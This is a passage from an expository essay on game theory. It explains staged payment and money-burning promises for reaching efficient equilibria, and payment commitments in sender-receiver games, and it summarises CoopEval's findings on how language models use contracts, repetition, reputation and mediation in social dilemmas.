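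Player 2 might try to preserve (A, A) by promising, in the same round, to pay player 1 δ if both play A. That makes B the dominant action for player 2 instead, and the result is again (B, B). Player 1 has an incentive to bring this about because the players can share at most 12, so any agreement that gives player 2 more than 5 leaves player 1 with less than 7.

If each player got 5.5 from (A, A), a cap below 0.25 would be too small to move them away from it in one round. With a cap of 0.2, five rounds of burning would reduce the tempting payoffs from 7 to 6, making (C, C) an equilibrium.

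The key property of the fallback equilibrium is that it is *punishable*. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if every payoff changes by less than δ, the new game still has an equilibrium that gives each player less than their original fallback payoff plus ε.

Punishability is hard to check directly, so Geffner and colleagues use a simpler condition that implies it. An equilibrium is *non-degenerate* if it meets two requirements:

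- Every action that a player doesn't use is strictly worse for that player than the ones they do use.
- The equations that determine the players' probabilities have a non-zero determinant, so that a small change in payoffs moves the solution only slightly.

For example, suppose two players each get 5 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and 1 if one chooses the first and the other the second. A third action does worse. A player is willing to mix the first two actions only if the opponent plays the first with a probability p that satisfies

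5p + (1 − p) = p + 5(1 − p),

which gives p = ½. If the first 5 rises to 5.1, p moves only to about 0.494, so the equilibrium survives. Most equilibria are non-degenerate. (A, A) in the counterexample is not, because B is tied with A.

### What the players can reach

The main theorem concerns any finite game with any number of players. Let σ be a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, let w be the highest social welfare in the game, and pick any payoffs x₁, …, xₙ such that

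x₁ + … + xₙ = w and xᵢ > uᵢ(σ) for every player i.

Then for some cap δ > 0, the staged game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player i gets exactly xᵢ. The players can divide the maximum welfare in any way that leaves everyone better off than σ. In the prisoner's dilemma, where σ is mutual defection, one such division gives 0.9 to one player and −0.9 to the other. No combination of actions produces those payoffs, so even program equilibrium cannot achieve them.

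A second theorem covers players who can burn money but not transfer it. If some outcome is better for everyone than σ, then for every small enough δ there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players reach that outcome with its payoffs unchanged. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cap of 0.25, each player promises in each of four rounds to burn another 0.25 if they defect while the other cooperates. The gain from defecting against a cooperator falls from 1 to 0, and both cooperate. Neither burns any money, because the promises apply only to outcomes that don't occur.

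As printed, the second theorem requires only that σ be a Nash equilibrium, but its proof also uses non-degeneracy. The counterexample shows that this condition is necessary. There, Player 1 can make B dominant just by promising to burn δ at (A, A), and so get 9 instead of the 6 at (C, C).

Money burning is also weaker than transfers, because the best outcome for the group may leave someone worse off than under σ. In the game with six promises, player 2 gets −3 at (B, B), and burning money cannot raise that payoff.

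### How the proof works

The players need a series of small changes to the game that eventually makes the target an equilibrium. After each round, even if one player has misused that round, the game must still have a punishment equilibrium that is worse for everyone than the target.

This is easiest when the target uses actions that σ never uses. In one example, the players play rock-paper-scissors under σ, and each gets 3 on average. If both play a fourth action, each gets 4, but either could get 6 by switching to the first action. The players burn that 6 down to 4, which takes 2/δ rounds, rounded up. Since σ never reaches those outcomes, the burning doesn't affect it.

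The hardest case is when σ mixes all the actions, including those in the target. Lowering any single payoff then upsets the indifference between actions that makes players willing to mix. Geffner and colleagues lower several payoffs together so that the effects on this indifference cancel out. This gives a continuous path of games along which payoffs only fall, the target's payoffs stay the same and σ remains a non-degenerate equilibrium. At the end of the path, the target is an equilibrium too. Each game on the path tolerates a deviation of some size, and because the path is closed and bounded, a single δ works for the whole path. The players then move along it in steps of at most δ.

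With transfers, they first redistribute payoffs until the target gives each player xᵢ, again without disturbing σ. They then use the burning method to make the target an equilibrium.

The number of rounds is at most of the order of n · U · A / δ, where n is the number of players, U is the highest payoff and A is the largest number of actions any player has. Halving the cap δ therefore doubles this bound. The proof shows that a suitable δ exists, and one could derive a value from it, but Geffner and colleagues expect that value to be far smaller than most games require. They also assume that everyone knows all the payoffs, and think that players with private information would probably need a different approach.

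### Whether players would find the good equilibrium

An equilibrium that exists is not necessarily the one that players reach. Geffner and colleagues consider three worries about this:

- *The promises may be too intricate for players to work out.* They reply that the paper spells out the promises for each target.
- *Players may disagree about how to divide the gains.* They suggest a default for when there is no explicit agreement, such as an equal split.
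- *The promises may create new, bad equilibria.* They reply that these can't be much worse than the original ones, because any player can end the phase after the first small promises.

They add that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests align, but concede that none of this guarantees a good result.

The first and third replies are reasonable, but the second replaces one problem with another, because the players still have to agree on the default. One might prefer an equal split while another prefers a split in proportion to what each had before. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem" and look instead for commitments that leave everyone better off however the players would have played. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage and expect different outcomes.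 The countries agree to play a symbolic version of the dispute first and to act on its result, with terms that make each possible result at least as good for both as the matching result in the real dispute.

The threat behind the staged protocol also has a weakness. Suppose player 1 stops after four of the six promises. (B, B) is then an equilibrium that gives player 1 6 and player 2 1, but the plan tells both players to play A and get 0. Both would gain by switching to B together, and player 1 would get 6 instead of the 4 it gets after making all six promises. Subgame perfection allows the threat because A is still the best response to A. But the threat deters player 1 only if player 2 seems willing to give up 1 to carry it out.

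### Contracts between language models

There is some evidence on how AI agents handle contracts, though not on the staged protocol itself. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from 2025 or earlier in four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other's price. They told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral names and had the models play each other in every combination, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

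They compared four devices with the unmodified games. With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, agents changed partners but saw their new partner's record, and in one variant also the records of that partner's earlier partners. With mediation, agents could let a mediator act for them. With contracts, they could agree on payments.

The first column of results gives the average score across all the models, scaled so that 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 is the score when everyone cooperates. The second gives the average after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

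| Device | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any device, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost all the time. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four devices, including reputation with the fuller records, can support cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences come from how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use because they state the new incentives openly, while reputation requires agents to interpret long histories. Tewolde also warns that the experiment compared particular versions of each device and that others might rank differently.

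The contracts worked differently from Geffner's staged promises. Each agent proposed a complete contract that set a payment or charge for each action, shared equally among the other players. The agents then voted for the proposals they approved of, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it. No agent could impose a promise like the 20 in Chicken, because the others could refuse to sign. A refusal also restored the original game, so the contracts were closer to the rollback benchmark than to the staged protocol. The agents never had to build an agreement in small steps or punish anyone for breaking off.

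In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection for every player, whatever the others did, and in the prisoner's dilemma 81% did. In the trust game, the success rate was 50–67% for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 83%. A separate test used the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is already an equilibrium and players only have to coordinate on it. Contracts were the only device that didn't solve this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

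Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have scored if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely between runs.

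## Promising payments when one player knows more

The staged protocol assumes that everyone knows all the payoffs. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner studies promises of payment when one player has information the other needs.

In one of his examples, a shopkeeper knows whether a product is defective but profits from any sale. The customer learns nothing from the advice to buy, because the shopkeeper would give it either way. If the shopkeeper promises a refund for a defective product, selling one becomes less attractive and the advice more believable. The customer can also make the promise. If a technician knows whether a repair would work but earns more by selling a replacement, the customer can promise a tip for a successful repair.

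Geffner calls the informed player the *sender* and the player who acts the *receiver*. The game runs as follows:

1. One or both players promise payments for particular combinations of a state (such as "defective") and an action (such as "buy"). They can promise to pay each other or to burn money.
2. Chance draws the state, and only the sender sees it.
3. The sender gives advice, which is cheap talk.
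4. The receiver chooses an action.
5. The state is now verifiable, and the players pay whatever they promised for what happened.

The sender never promises to be honest, and nothing reveals the state before the receiver acts. Promising payments is therefore a weaker device than the ones DiGiovanni and Clifton studied, which disclose private information directly. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, had already studied receivers who pay for advice but make the decision themselves. They found that a contract can make the adviser reveal everything, but that such a contract is never the best one. Geffner lets either or both players promise payments and asks whether the order of the promises matters.

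### What one player can secure alone

There is always a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the sender's message is unrelated to the state and the receiver ignores it and takes whichever action is best on average. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the receiver learns nothing from the message and the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores it. A natural benchmark is therefore the *best constant action*, the one that gives the highest average welfare if the receiver takes it in every state.

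If only the receiver can promise payments, these promises guarantee the receiver no more than the babbling payoff b, the most the receiver can get on average by ignoring advice, because babbling may follow any promise. A sender who can promise payments can secure at least W − b in every equilibrium, where W is the welfare of the best constant action.

Suppose that always buying is worth 5 to the shopkeeper and 1 to the customer on average, while never buying is worth 0 and 2. Then W is 6 and b is 2. The shopkeeper pays the customer 1 for buying and keeps 4. The shopkeeper also promises to burn money if the customer declines, in amounts that make a sale equally valuable to the shopkeeper in every state. The shopkeeper's advice then carries no information, so the customer decides by the average payoffs and buys.

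### When both players make promises

Geffner's main example has abstract labels, but it fits the shop. The product is equally likely to be sound or defective, and the shopkeeper's payoff comes first. The rows are states, so the customer is the only one who chooses:

| | Buy | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Defective** | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

Without promises, the shopkeeper always wants a sale, so the customer ignores the advice. Buying gives the customer 2 on average and declining gives 1, so the customer buys. The shopkeeper gets 4, and welfare is 6, the highest possible, because selling even a defective product yields 4 in total, while declining it yields 2.

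Now both players make promises at the same time. If the customer buys a defective product, the shopkeeper will burn 5 and the customer will burn 12. Neither wants that sale any more, so the shopkeeper tells the truth and the customer buys only sound products. Nobody burns anything, because no defective product is sold. The shopkeeper gets 2 on average and the customer gets 3. Welfare falls to 5 because the customer now declines defective products.

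The shopkeeper would prefer the original 4, but withdrawing the promise to burn 5 leaves the customer's promise in force. In this equilibrium, the players also respond to any change of promises by babbling. A customer with no information expects −4 from buying and 1 from declining, so the shopkeeper would have to pay 5 on average to get a sale worth 4. The customer doesn't want to change anything either, because babbling would bring at most 2 instead of 3. As with the promise of 20 in Chicken, a promised payment that is never made removes the other player's alternatives.

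If the sender promises first, a shopkeeper considering a different promise can no longer treat the customer's promise as fixed. Geffner proves that, in any game with finitely many states and actions, the worst equilibrium then has exactly the same welfare as the best constant action. The sender again uses burning to rank the actions the same way in every state, with gaps so large that the receiver would lose money by paying to change the ranking. In the shop, always buying is the best possible outcome, so every equilibrium has welfare 6.

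Welfare can fall as low as 2 if the customer promises first. In one such equilibrium, the customer promises to burn 6 after buying a sound product and 7 after buying a defective one. The shopkeeper responds by promising to pay the customer 4 for buying a sound product, to burn 5 if the customer buys a defective one, and to burn 1 if the customer declines a sound one. The customer again buys only sound products. After such a sale, the shopkeeper hands over the whole 4, and the customer has 8, burns 6 and keeps 2. Average payoffs are 0 for the shopkeeper and 2 for the customer. Declining defective products lowers average welfare by 1, as before, and the customer's burning, which this time actually happens, lowers it by another 3.

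The shopkeeper accepts 0 because any other response leads to babbling. The customer would then expect −4.5 from buying and 1 from declining, so the shopkeeper would have to pay 5.5 to make a sale. The customer could also get 2 without promising anything, so has no positive reason to make these promises. Slightly higher payoffs would provide one. For games with two actions, Geffner works out every pair of payoffs that can arise when the receiver promises first. In the shop, these are all the pairs that give the shopkeeper at least 0, the customer at least 2 and both together at most 5, plus the single pair in which the shopkeeper gets 4 and the customer 2. The shopkeeper can therefore get 0.1 and the customer 2.1, in which case both would lose by deviating.

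### A better outcome that only one order allows

In Geffner's second example, the players disagree in both states. One can picture a financial adviser who knows which of two funds pays the adviser a commission of 3. The client gains 2 from the other fund and nothing from this one. Each fund is equally likely to be the one with the commission:

| | Choose fund A | Choose fund B |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays the commission** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
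| **B pays the commission** | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Welfare is 3 if the client always chooses the fund with the commission. If the client ignores the advice, the adviser gets 1.5 on average and the client gets 1, for a total of 2.5.

An obvious solution is to share the commission. Suppose the adviser promises the client a rebate of 1.25 for choosing the fund that pays the commission, and the client promises to burn 1 after choosing the other fund. The client then gets 1.25 by following the advice and 1 by doing the opposite. Both players are better off than before.

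With simultaneous promises, however, the client can do better by withdrawing the promise to burn. The rebate stays in force, so a client who always picks fund A gets 1 on average from the fund and receives the rebate half the time, for an average total of 1.625. The same is true if the adviser promises first.

No other promises solve the problem. Let x be the probability that the client chooses the fund with the commission, and T the average amount that the adviser pays the client. The adviser can secure 1.5 by promising nothing and giving the same advice in both states. The client can secure at least 1 + T/2 by making no promises and always choosing the fund with the larger average rebate. An equilibrium must give each of them at least this much:

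3x − T ≥ 3/2 and 2(1 − x) + T ≥ 1 + T/2

So T must be at least 4x − 2 and at most 3x − 3/2, which is possible only if x ≤ ½. Welfare is 2 + x, so it cannot exceed 5/2. Payments from the client to the adviser, or burning by either, only tighten the limit.

The rebate of 1.25 works if the client promises first. At that point the adviser has not yet offered the rebate, and a client who refuses to promise to burn ends up in a babbling equilibrium and gets 1. Geffner proves that an efficient equilibrium always exists when the receiver promises first, regardless of the number of actions.

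The table gives the welfare in both examples:

| Who promises | Shop: worst equilibrium | Shop: best equilibrium | Funds: best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Both at once | 5 or less | 6 | 2.5 |
| Sender first | 6 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Receiver first | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can be harmful even when all players have full information. Geffner's results show that the harm depends on the order in which the players make promises, and that no order is best on both counts. The guarantee when the sender promises first is modest, because the best constant action makes no use of what the sender knows. When the right action varies a lot from state to state, this guarantee may be far below what honest advice could achieve.

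### Finding the best promise

Geffner also asks how hard it is for one player to work out the most profitable promise, assuming that a favourable equilibrium follows. With two actions, this is easy for the receiver and takes time proportional to the number of states. In each state where the players disagree, the receiver compares their gain from getting their way with the sender's loss. If the gain is larger, the receiver promises a tip equal to the loss. The receiver then checks whether the result is better than babbling.

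The sender's problem is NP-hard even with two actions, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The difficulty comes from choosing the promises, because with two actions and no payments, the sender's best equilibrium is easy to compute, as Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023).

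Geffner proves this by turning the knapsack problem into a game. The problem is to choose items whose total value reaches a target without exceeding a weight limit. In the game, each item is a state where the sender would like to give self-serving advice. The sender becomes willing to give honest advice in that state if it promises to give up everything it would gain from self-serving advice. The item's weight is the cost of this promise to the sender, and its value is the receiver's gain. The receiver follows the advice only if its total gain is large enough.

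For example, suppose the advice must become worth 70 more to the customer before the customer will follow it. Honesty about product A costs the shopkeeper 3 and is worth 50 to the customer, while honesty about product B costs 4 and is worth 60. These figures are averages that account for how often each product comes up. Honesty about only one product leaves a gap of at least 10, and paying the customer to close it would cost at least that much. The cheapest option is therefore to be honest about both, which costs 7. This is easy to work out for two products, but with hundreds there may be no quick way to find the cheapest combination.

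The difficulty disappears if the sender can promise by lottery. The sender publicly commits to the odds of different sets of promises, and only the sender sees which set is drawn. The shopkeeper can now always be honest about A and be honest about B a third of the time. This is worth 50 + 20 to the customer and costs only 3 + 4/3, or about 4.33. The best lottery needs at most two sets of promises, which differ in a single state. The sender can find it by ranking the states by how much the receiver gains for each unit the sender gives up. With n states, this takes time of order n log n, only slightly more than reading through the list.

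The sender can also pay the receiver to follow the advice. Suppose that following it is worth v to the receiver before any payments, and that always taking the first or second action is worth R₀ or R₁. The sender must then pay at least

max(R₀ − v, 0) + max(R₁ − v, 0)

on average. If v is below both R₀ and R₁, closing a gap of 1 costs 2, because paying for one recommended action also makes it more attractive to take that action all the time. Better advice is then the cheaper option in any state where the receiver gains more than half of what the sender loses.

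The draw must be private. If the receiver saw it too, each outcome would be a game with fixed promises, and an average of such games cannot beat the best one. A sender who has to use fixed promises can still come close to the lottery's result by always being honest about the one state where the lottery makes the sender honest only some of the time. In the example, that state is B, and the change costs 2.67 more. The loss never exceeds the average amount the sender has at stake in a single state.

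### Persuasion by contract

The lottery lets the sender achieve as much as she could by committing in advance to what information the receiver will get, which economists usually treat as a separate power. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this power with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the law requires a full and honest report of the result.

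An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of all defendants, half of them guilty. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting an incriminated defendant, and by assumption convicts.

In Geffner's model, no law makes the prosecutor report honestly, but a contract can replace such a law. Suppose that with probability 4/7, the prosecutor must burn 2 if the judge convicts an innocent person, and otherwise owes nothing. Only the prosecutor knows whether the penalty applies. A conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor, who therefore asks for convictions only of the guilty when the penalty applies, and asks for one in every case when it doesn't. Overall, the prosecutor asks for a conviction in 60% of cases,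 and half of those defendants are guilty, as before. The prosecutor never has to burn anything. A penalty that always applied would have produced convictions in only 30% of cases.

This works for any finite number of states and actions. If the sender can only burn money, the best lottery gives the sender exactly the same payoff as Bayesian persuasion. If the sender can also pay the receiver, the payoff matches what Dughmi, Niazadeh and colleagues (2019) obtain in *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* by adding payments for following recommendations. With n states and m actions, the sender needs at most n(m − 1) + 1 sets of promises and can find them in polynomial time.

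More persuasive advice is not necessarily more useful to the receiver. The judge in the example reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, which is no better than acquitting everyone.

### What the model assumes

All of these contracts require someone to establish the state afterwards and enforce the payments. This is realistic when the state is whether an appliance is faulty, but much less so when it is whether a defendant is guilty, which may never be known.

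Players in Geffner's model make their promises before the state is drawn, so a promise cannot reveal what the sender knows. Real shopkeepers often know their stock when they offer a guarantee, and customers may reasonably take the offer as a sign of quality, an effect the model leaves out.

Promises can also be of any size. In the shop, the customer promises to burn 12, although no purchase is worth more than 4 to them. The threat would still work with 6, but with anything less the shopkeeper would gain by dropping the promise to burn 5. A low enough cap on promises would therefore remove this equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues used a cap to prevent harmful promises in their staged protocol, but Geffner leaves open which of his guarantees would still hold with a cap here.

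The players must also know each other's payoffs to calculate the right amounts. Geffner suggests studying whether players who don't know them could learn good promises by dealing with each other repeatedly, and whether the advantages of each order would remain. He also leaves open what the full range of payoffs is when the receiver goes first and there are more than two actions.

Geffner states that he used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to develop detailed proofs from his outlines. They also helped draft the text and find errors, and suggested extending some results from two actions to any finite number. He directed the research and takes full responsibility for the results.
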